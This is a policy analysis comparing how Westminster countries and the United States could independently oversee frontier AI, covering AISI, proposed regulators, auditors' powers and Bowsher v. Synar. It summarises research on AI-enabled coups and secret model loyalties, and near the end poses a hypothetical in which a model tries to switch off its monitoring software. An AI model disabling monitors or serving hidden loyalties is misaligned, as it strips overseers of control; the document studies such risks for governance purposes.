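### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has the expertise that the Canadian commissioner would have had to build. It has tested frontier models since 2023, but no statute established it, and it began as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. After becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham gave the AI brief to Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet and holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and a new business department, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human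 Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, as the leading companies mostly have so far. In a Lords debate that June (Hansard, 2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that AISI had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, added that when Anthropic gave a few partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, AISI was the only government body outside America to receive it for safety testing.

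Anthropic could have refused, and other developers may have done so. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to name any company that had denied AISI access before release, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can also only advise a developer to reduce a risk it finds, and cannot make the developer do it.

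Ministers have defended this arrangement for years. When a member asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system before its release. He could name only the legal conditions on automated decisions. He explained that other regulators mostly check after release whether a company has complied with the law, while AISI works with developers beforehand (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The weakness is that AISI, which is meant to catch dangerous models early, depends on their developers' consent.

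AISI's links with Parliament are just as informal. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away at party conferences (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI did appear on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The delay may have been just poor administration, but the Comptroller and Auditor General would probably not keep the Public Accounts Committee waiting that long.

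In a letter that reached Burnham on 29 November, AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish the rest that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He was open about the warning, but members heard it because the Prime Minister chose to tell them, whereas an officer of Parliament could have sent it straight to the Speaker.

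### Who would control a British regulator

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, Labour promised to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced an AI bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Meanwhile, members of both houses produced their own plans.

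In 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced a bill to create an AI Authority. The authority would coordinate existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor risks that cut across sectors, according to Holmes's *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* requires the Secretary of State to create this body by regulations. None of the bill's nine clauses is devoted to appointments or funding, so the minister would presumably settle both. Under Holmes's March 2025 version, the minister could also change the authority's functions or dissolve it after consultation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act 2025 including establishment of the AI Authority*. A government could therefore abolish the regulator without passing an Act, whereas Ontario's government had to pass one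 to abolish its environmental commissioner.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, wants a stronger body. In September 2026 it called for a single statutory AI regulator that could issue codes of practice, require companies to disclose information and punish those that broke the rules. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee would ban some uses outright, along with very powerful systems that risked causing widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control.

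The Joint Committee on Human Rights repeatedly describes the new body as independent. But *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced the plan, does not specify who would appoint the body's head, how long the head would serve or who would decide the body's budget. These details matter more if the regulator can keep a product off the market than if it only coordinates other regulators, because companies and ministers would have more reason to pressure it.

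The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in British law. For example, nobody has a statutory right of access to models, developers do not have to report serious incidents, and no public body can halt the release of a dangerous model. The committee also wants independent checks on companies' safety claims and controls on how developers use powerful models internally before releasing them.

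The committee wrote in its summary that decisions about how much risk to accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The members thus accepted ministerial responsibility as the basis of the system. The summary does not name the body that should hold the new powers or specify who would appoint and pay its head.

Other proposals focus on AISI. Tarassenko drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models and advise both the government and Parliament, but it was not drawn in the ballot that gives backbenchers' bills time for debate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also proposes an independent AISI, at arm's length from ministers but without regulatory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, would make AISI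 an "independent AI regulator" and keep it under a ministry.

| Proposal | Who would appoint and fund it | Place of ministers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI and Data Commissioner | The industry minister, from the department's staff and budget | Direct control | Audits and orders to stop, if the minister delegated them |
| Holmes's AI Authority | Left to a minister's regulations | Could change its functions or dissolve it | Coordinating other regulators |
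| Joint Committee on Human Rights' regulator | Left open in the announcement | Left open, though the body would be "independent" | Codes, disclosure and penalties |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's safeguards | Left open in the summary | Government decides what risk is acceptable | Access to models, incident reports and power to halt |
| Tarassenko's AISI | Left open in his speech | Would receive its advice, as Parliament would | Testing and advice |
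| ControlAI's AISI | Left open, but the body would sit under a ministry | A ministry would oversee it | Setting and enforcing safety standards |

British governments use the word "independent" loosely. In 2025 the government described the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, as an independent regulator that was "accountable to Parliament", even though a ministry was its sponsor (Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2025)). A new AI regulator could be described the same way even if Parliament had no say in its budget. It would probably take this form by default, since British governments have created many such regulators and very few officers of Parliament.

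Some peers oppose any single regulator. Lord Markham argued in the June debate that AI would affect too many fields for one body to cover, and Lord Young feared that the cost of compliance would protect large companies from small rivals. Lloyd agreed that existing regulators understood their own sectors best. Holmes asked her what would happen in a field with no competent regulator. That question is especially awkward for frontier models, because developers build and test them before they enter any sector.

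The government has given mixed signals since. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At his party's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law, because letting owners of copied material sue a developer is different from banning training. Copyright law also does not give anyone the right to inspect a model for danger.

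By the end of November Burnham had gone further, telling MPs that humans must be able to control AI at every level, and that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage the risks. He offered these as principles for an international discussion and did not propose a British regulator to apply them.

### Australia and New Zealand

Most proposals in the other two countries have been for independent offices outside parliament. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an AI Safety Commissioner, who would hold an independent statutory office and advise regulators and the government. In November 2025 the federal government announced an AI Safety Institute within its industry department, an arrangement closer to AISI's.

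In 2019, University of Otago researchers recommended an independent regulator for the New Zealand government's use of predictive algorithms. The next year the government introduced a voluntary charter for its agencies. The proposed regulator would have been a better candidate for an officer of Parliament than most of those proposed in Britain, because it would have checked only the state, as New Zealand's criteria for such officers require.

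### The case for keeping an AI watchdog away from ministers

Tarassenko wanted a statute because ministers change. He pointed out that a future British government might share President Trump's view of AI governance and could repurpose AISI or close it overnight. Under his bill, closing it would take another Act. A determined majority could still pass one, as Ontario showed, but the government would have to defend the change in public.

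Some writers see a more serious danger, that AI could help someone seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who tried to seize power in the past needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. They argue that advanced AI could do much of that work instead. They worry especially about systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. They propose, among other remedies, spreading access and oversight among several independent groups so that no single person controls the technology unobserved.

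If they are right, an inspector inside the executive is badly placed, because a head of government planning such a coup would control the inspector's job and could decide who saw the inspector's reports. An officer of Parliament would at least have a route to the opposition. How much this argument should count depends on whether the same leader controls the legislature and on how likely such a coup is in a country like Britain or Canada, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

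A more ordinary argument applies even without a coup. Ministers who have promised growth from AI, or who have paid for a large national project, will be embarrassed if a test goes badly. Even if they never order anyone to hide the result, officials who depend on them can delay a report or soften its wording, and Parliament would have trouble detecting this.

### The case for ministers

Ministers can act faster than Parliament. By the time Burnham spoke to MPs, he had talked directly to the leading AI companies and to other heads of government, which no auditor could have done. A warning about an imminent cyber-attack would be useless to a committee that next met in a fortnight. Speed is a good reason for ministers to hold emergency powers, but a weaker reason for them to control the inspector, who could warn ministers and Parliament on the same day.

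Secrecy is a more difficult problem. Lloyd told peers that AISI shares its findings with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security organisations. Those findings may include working methods for attacking a computer network, and developers may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the recipient to keep it secret. The example of New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security suggests that an inspector can manage this problem, but that the members who would receive the findings cannot yet do so.

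An officer of Parliament may also be poorly suited to enforcement. A regulator that orders companies to withdraw products needs investigators and lawyers, and must defend its decisions in court. If an officer of Parliament did this work, companies would lobby members about individual cases, and the committee that reviewed the officer's budget might find it hard to ignore them. Under Canada's plan for its Privacy Commissioner, a separate tribunal would have imposed the fines, which is one answer to this problem. But the Commissioner would have enforced fairly settled law, while an AI regulator would have to develop many of its own rules as it went along.

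The best argument for letting ministers decide is that voters can remove them. Someone has to choose how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for better medicine or faster growth, and no test can settle that. An official appointed for ten years has no better claim to make that choice than anyone else, and would be hard to remove after choosing badly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was probably right to leave such decisions with the government.

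But ministers can decide what risk is acceptable without also controlling the evidence about it. Tarassenko's plan partly separates the two. His independent AISI would advise on whether an AI system was safe to use, and ministers could act on its advice, if necessary using powers to amend Acts of Parliament by order. AISI would also advise Parliament, so members could see when ministers had rejected a warning and ask them why.

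The British plans deal mostly with private developers. A regulator under a minister may work well enough for those, since the minister and the company are separate and often disagree. That regulator would be much weaker if the government built frontier AI itself. Burnham's principle of independent verification, for example, covers whether developers are managing the risks. If the government were the developer, the experts would be checking the work of the ministers who had appointed them.

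## What the cases share, and how they compare with the United States

Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Australia all make their national auditor hard to dismiss. But two leave ministers in charge of the auditor's budget, and none lets the auditor stop a project that Parliament has lawfully funded. The American auditor, the Comptroller General, cannot stop one either. Congress, however, can refuse the executive money without bringing down the government, though that helps mainly when the president's opponents control at least one house.

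| Question | Britain | Canada | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The King, after a Commons vote that needs the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and winning votes in both houses | Governor-General, after a cross-party committee agrees and the House votes | Governor-General, after a parliamentary committee approves the Prime Minister's candidate |
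| For how long? | 10 years, once | 10 years, once | Up to 7 years, once | 10 years, once |
| Who can remove? | Both houses; no grounds listed | Cabinet, for cause, after a request from both houses | Governor-General, on four grounds, after a vote of the House | Governor-General, for misbehaviour or incapacity, after votes in both houses |
| Who sets the budget? | Public Accounts Commission | Ministers | Officers of Parliament Committee | Ministers, after hearing a committee's view |
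| What may the auditor see? | Documents and explanations from audited bodies | Departments' information, but cabinet papers only by agreement | Documents and sworn evidence from anyone; public premises | Documents and sworn evidence from anyone; government premises |
| Who receives reports? | House of Commons | House of Commons | The House | Both houses, without anything the Attorney-General certifies as too sensitive |
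| Can the auditor stop anything? | Only money that Parliament has not authorised | No | Only unlawful payments | No |

### Budgets, vetoes and the power to stop

The countries differ most clearly in the budget row. The accounting scholar Warwick Funnell divides an auditor's independence into legal, political and financial parts. Under his scheme, which *Independent Officers of Parliament* adopts, an auditor who has legal and political independence but depends on ministers for money has only "conditional" independence. The auditors of Canada and Australia fall into this category.

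*Independent Officers of Parliament* also compared Britain, New Zealand, Australia and the Australian Capital Territory on how far the government determines the auditor's budget and how far it can influence the appointment. Britain and New Zealand did best. The comparison relies on statutes and earlier studies, so it measures how well the rules protect an auditor, not what the auditor achieves. It also leaves out Canada, which fits the theory poorly. Sheila Fraser's budget went through the Minister of Finance, yet her sponsorship audit did more damage to a government than any other audit described here. Control of the budget probably has less effect on a single audit than on how many audits an office can afford over ten years, as the Australian office found.

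By long practice, the British opposition can veto an appointment. New Zealand's unanimity rule normally gives a veto to every party on the selection panel, while Canada's opposition leaders have none. Australia's committee can reject a candidate, but government members can approve one on their own if they hold a majority. A veto keeps out a minister's favourite, but it does not ensure that the person chosen is suitable, as New Zealand found with Martin Matthews.

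Only the British and New Zealand auditors can block spending, and neither can do so because a project is dangerous.

### Ackerman's case for parliamentary government

In *The New Separation of Powers* (2000), Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, advised countries writing constitutions not to copy the American one. He recommended "constrained parliamentarianism", in which the cabinet depends on an elected chamber, as in the Westminster system, but a written constitution, a constitutional court and other independent institutions limit what the chamber's majority can do. His examples include Germany, Japan, South Africa and Canada.

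Part of his argument concerns civil servants, whose honesty an auditor relies on:

1. Civil servants in a parliamentary system work for one set of politicians at a time. Those politicians face an election, want results quickly and will punish anyone who obstructs them.
2. The same civil servants expect to work for the other party one day, so they avoid becoming attached to the present one. The safest course is to be competent and neutral.
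3. American officials have two masters, the president and Congress, and either can punish them. They survive by finding allies in congressional committees and interest groups.
4. Presidents respond by putting loyalists into the agencies, which makes the agencies more political still.

Ackerman concludes that "parliamentarianism breeds neutral competence, separationism fosters politicized professionalism". "Separationism" is his word for the American division of power. If he is right, an auditor should get more candid answers in Britain or Canada than in the United States.

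But neutrality in this sense means serving whichever minister is in office, which is different from being candid with Parliament. The officials who misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt worked in a parliamentary system and were protecting a scheme their ministers wanted. An American official who doubts a project can take those doubts to a second group of politicians who may welcome the information, so the rivalry that Ackerman dislikes could help an auditor.

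Ackerman also wanted constitutions to create an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption. He would give its members high salaries that politicians could not cut, and careers in which they never had to work for someone they had investigated. The constitution would guarantee the branch a fixed minimum share of government revenue, since politicians might otherwise shrink it to a few well-paid people with no staff. None of the four national auditors has such a guarantee. The closest is a request in Australia, not yet granted, for funding that grows with government spending.

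His evidence that such a branch can work is thin. He cites the anti-corruption agencies of Hong Kong and Singapore, but concedes in a footnote that both places were autocracies at the time and that the agencies reported directly to the head of government. That arrangement is nearly the opposite of reporting to a legislature, and the agencies succeeded because the head of government wanted them to.

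The four countries do not fit Ackerman's theory neatly either. He rejects the pure Westminster model, in which a parliamentary majority can pass any law, and lists Canada among the better alternatives. Yet Britain, where that model originated, protects its auditor's budget and appointment better than Canada does. Canada's constitution limits what Parliament may do to courts and individual rights, but the auditor's protections are in an ordinary statute. Bell finds that Canada's agents of Parliament already do much of what Ackerman presented to Americans as new. They do it without the constitutional status he thought they needed.

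### A fourth branch of government

Other scholars have extended Ackerman's idea to a "fourth branch" of independent institutions, such as election commissions, anti-corruption agencies and auditors, alongside the legislature, the executive and the courts. Mark Tushnet of Harvard, author of *The New Fourth Branch* (2021), argues that such bodies are necessary because the older branches have a conflict of interest. For example, a party in power cannot be trusted to write fair rules for an election that might remove it. In the book's chapter *Audit Agencies*, he counts auditors among the oldest of these institutions, since they have long looked for waste and for payments to cronies.

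*Guarantor Institutions* (Khaitan 2021) states the theory more precisely. Tarunabh Khaitan, then a constitutional lawyer at Oxford, calls a rule "non-self-enforcing" if powerful people have both a reason and the ability to break it. A rule that a majority vote passes a bill largely enforces itself, because the majority wants it enforced, but a rule that protects the opposition's rights does not. A "guarantor institution" is a body that a constitution sets up to make one non-self-enforcing rule hold over time.

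Khaitan thinks a guarantor needs expertise, independence from people who might want to break the rule, and accountability to people who want it kept. He also distinguishes the capacity to speak, such as by announcing that someone has broken a rule, from the capacity to act. Preventing a breach usually takes people who can act physically, for example by counting ballots or searching a building. On this view, Ackerman's integrity branch consists mostly of checkers, who respond after a breach, whereas a guarantor may have to prevent one.

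The distinction is useful for AI. Suppose a country adopted a rule that the state must not train a model it cannot control. Ministers racing a rival country would have a reason to break the rule and would own the computers needed to do so. An auditor could report the breach afterwards, but that might be too late. A guarantor in Khaitan's sense would need a way to enter the laboratory and stop the training run before it started.

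Khaitan also argues that a guarantor needs entrenchment. He says it is often unwise to entrench a rule without entrenching its enforcer, because a hostile government can leave the rule alone and abolish the enforcer. Only a few of the offices described here are formally entrenched, Victoria's auditor among them. Khaitan accepts that strong political custom can count as entrenchment, so Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General might qualify, but he warns that one shameless government can do great damage to such customs.

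He thinks opposition parties should have a say in choosing a guarantor, so that the losers of an election trust it as well as the winners. He cites Australia's Auditor-General Act as one example of a law that gives them a say, though the committee may be able to approve an appointment without any opposition votes.

Both scholars are cautious about what these bodies can achieve. Khaitan points out that a captured guarantor can make a violation look legitimate, much as the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt helped ministers defend the scheme. According to the publisher's summary of Tushnet's book, his case studies, which include audit bureaus, show that some institutions failed to protect democracy and some undermined it.

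### A Congress elected separately

The main argument for the American system is that the president does not need the support of Congress to stay in office, so a senator can humiliate a president of the same party without causing an election. A government backbencher in Ottawa who helps to defeat the budget will probably bring down the government and may lose their own seat in the election that follows.

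The two systems differ most over money. Much of the US federal government, including the defence department, needs Congress to pass new spending laws every year, and either house can refuse. If the president's opponents control one house, they can deny money to a programme they distrust while the president stays in office. A Westminster house has the same legal power, but rejecting the government's budget normally counts as a vote of no confidence, so members seldom use that power over a single project.

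Congress also tells its auditor what to look at. According to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, the office does its work because congressional committees request it or a law requires it. A committee that asked for an audit has a reason to read the result, an advantage some Canadian officers lack. But the arrangement gives American auditors less freedom than British ones, whom nobody can order to begin an audit. A committee is also unlikely to ask about a secret project it doesn't know exists.

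*Virtues of Presidential Government* (2001), a reply to Ackerman, defends the American model partly on its popularity. It notes that France and Israel had moved from parliamentary government to directly electing a chief executive, while no country that began with a presidential system had moved the other way. This is weak evidence about oversight, since leaders may like presidencies for the power they give. Israel also voted that year to stop directly electing its prime minister.

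The more serious difficulty is that Congress may not act independently of the president, even though it is elected separately. When one party controls the presidency and both houses, its members may defend the president as loyally as government backbenchers defend a prime minister. Khaitan argues that one-party control is worse in a presidential system, because the party can write partisan election rules as easily as a parliamentary government could, but its opponents usually need to win the presidency and both houses to repeal them. In Victoria, by contrast, a new government reversed the 1997 audit law within months of taking office.

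Westminster houses can also resist the government when no party has a majority. Canada's opposition defeated Paul Martin's government in 2005, and New Zealand's proportional voting system makes single-party majorities rare. An auditor probably has more to gain from a legislature that the executive's party does not control than from a change to a presidential system.

### How the United States chooses its auditor

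The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term, longer than that of any of the four Westminster auditors. When the post falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people to the president. The president nominates someone, and the Senate decides whether to confirm the nominee. *The changing of GAO's guard*, a guide from the ethics campaign group CREW, explains that Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

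The United States has better rules for vacancies than Canada and Australia, where the cabinet or the prime minister can choose a temporary auditor without Parliament's approval. GAO says the departing Comptroller General must designate an acting successor from the office's staff. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025 amid what Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. Orice Williams Brown, one of his senior colleagues, took over.

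The permanent appointment has been much more partisan. In November 2026, shortly after the Democrats won the midterm elections, members of the outgoing Congress had 24 hours to find candidates. The previous search had taken more than a year, Heckman reported in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (2026), and leading Democrats called the new one a "sham". President Trump then chose Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office. Krawzak noted in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026) that this would put a senior presidential official in charge of an agency of the legislature. A Senate aide said the nomination had bypassed the usual bipartisan process, according to Heckman's *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (2026).

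Ueland has promised to oversee the administration properly. His critics doubt that promise because of a dispute over "pocket rescissions", in which a president cancels money that Congress has voted. GAO considers them unlawful. Cerin Lindgrensavage, who opposes the nomination, says Ueland has firmly supported the administration in such disputes (Lindgrensavage (2026), in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought’s deputy to be budget watchdog*). If the Senate confirms him, he could serve until 2041.

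A Senate committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, on party lines, according to the legal commentator Litman (2026). The British rule would have blocked his nomination unless an opposition politician agreed to it. But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, has stopped his party from confirming Ueland in a single vote with a batch of other nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*), and a British government backbencher has no comparable power to hold up an appointment. The Democrats' Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has also committed a Democratic majority to a bipartisan process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

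### Bowsher v. Synar

American law also limits what Congress can ask its auditor to do. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If forecasts showed the deficit exceeding the limit, the Comptroller General had to specify how much to cut from each programme, and the president had to order those cuts. Mike Synar, a member of Congress, challenged the law, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's part in it by seven votes to two.

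Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the court rested on four steps:

1. The Comptroller General had to interpret the Act and decide what cuts it required, and doing that is executing the law.
2. The Constitution gives the execution of the law to the executive branch. Congress may remove an executive officer only by impeachment.
3. Congress could also remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, for reasons as broad as "inefficiency".
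4. An officer who can lose the job in this way is subject to Congress's control. Through that officer, Congress would be executing its own laws.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that Congress could hardly use the threat of removal to control anyone, because removal would need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The ruling leaves GAO free to investigate and report. But Congress could not authorise the Comptroller General to order a government laboratory to stop training a model, at least while it can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution. It would have to give that power to someone in the executive branch, which runs the laboratory. Ackerman finds it curious that American constitutional doctrine is so unfavourable to an office like GAO.

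Westminster countries do not have the same bar. Their ministers sit in parliament, so their constitutions do not separate the legislature from the executive as Burger's argument requires. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the British and New Zealand auditors already have some control over payments. Chaplin's simple answer for Canada is that a sovereign Parliament "can confer responsibility on anyone", though she doubts that this settles whether the officers' authority is legitimate. Since 2019 Canada's Information Commissioner, an officer of Parliament, has been able to order departments to release records.

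Canada and Australia have written constitutions, and their courts could impose other limits. Australia's High Court, for example, reserves federal judicial power for courts, so an officer of Parliament could not convict or punish anyone, though an order to suspend a training run need not be a punishment.

New Zealand has a faint parallel to *Bowsher* in its rule that an officer should do only what the House could do itself. The House does not run laboratories, so giving an officer the power to halt one might break the rule, though members could ignore the rule. A Westminster parliament could therefore give an AI inspector the power to halt projects, which Congress could not give its own auditor. The next majority could also repeal that power with an ordinary Act.

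### A hypothetical secret laboratory

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry trains a frontier model in its own laboratory to find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. The project is classified. It needs only £90 million of new money, or the local equivalent, because it uses computers the ministry already owns. A real project could cost far more, which would make it easier to notice. Parliament has approved the money as part of a large defence research budget. In the second year, the laboratory's testers report that the model tried to switch off the software that monitors it. The director postpones a planned safety review and continues the training.

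| Stage | Britain | Canada | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the project | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Gaining access | Open for documents | Partly blocked: cabinet papers | Open | Open, unless regulations limit it |
| Judging safety | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |
| Reporting to Parliament | Partly blocked: secrecy | Partly blocked: secrecy | Partly blocked: secrecy | Blocked if the Attorney-General objects |
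| Halting the training | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

All four auditors examine the defence ministry's accounts, so any of them might find the project. But auditors look hardest at large sums, and the project's £90 million is a small part of a defence budget. Britain's custom of telling the Public Accounts Committee about secret projects, adopted after the Chevaline affair, would not help because it covers only projects of £250 million or more. The accounts would not show that the model had become dangerous, so the auditor would most likely learn of that from a worried employee.

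The New Zealand and Australian auditors are in the best position to investigate once they know about the laboratory. They can enter the building, read the testers' report and question the director under oath, although Australian regulations could restrict this if an intelligence agency ran the project. The British auditor can demand the documents and an explanation. The Canadian auditor can probably get the laboratory's files, but may not see the cabinet paper from which ministers learn about the risk. If the cabinet withheld it, she could complain to the House but could not get a court to order its release.

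All four offices would find it harder to judge the model than the director. Any competent auditor could establish that the director had put off a safety review after an alarming test, and that finding alone would be valuable. But learning whether the model would try again would require new experiments on it, and none of the offices has shown that it has the skills or the legal right to run them.

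The British auditor could brief the Public Accounts Committee's chair in private, but the chair could not tell the House what the model had done. In Canada and New Zealand, a public report would probably have to leave out the same facts. Australia's Attorney-General could forbid the auditor to give the material to any member of Parliament except ministers, as the Attorney-General did on a smaller scale with the Hawkei.

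No auditor could halt the training, because Parliament has lawfully voted the money. An auditor would have to persuade either the minister who approved the project or a house of parliament, which the minister's party may control.

In the United States, under *Bowsher*, Congress could not give the Comptroller General the power to halt the project. But GAO could send a classified report to congressional committees, which include members of both parties. If the president's opponents controlled either house, they could refuse to fund the laboratory the following year. That is a stronger response than any Westminster auditor could expect from a house with a government majority. But a training run may take only a few months, so the laboratory could finish the model before its money ran out.
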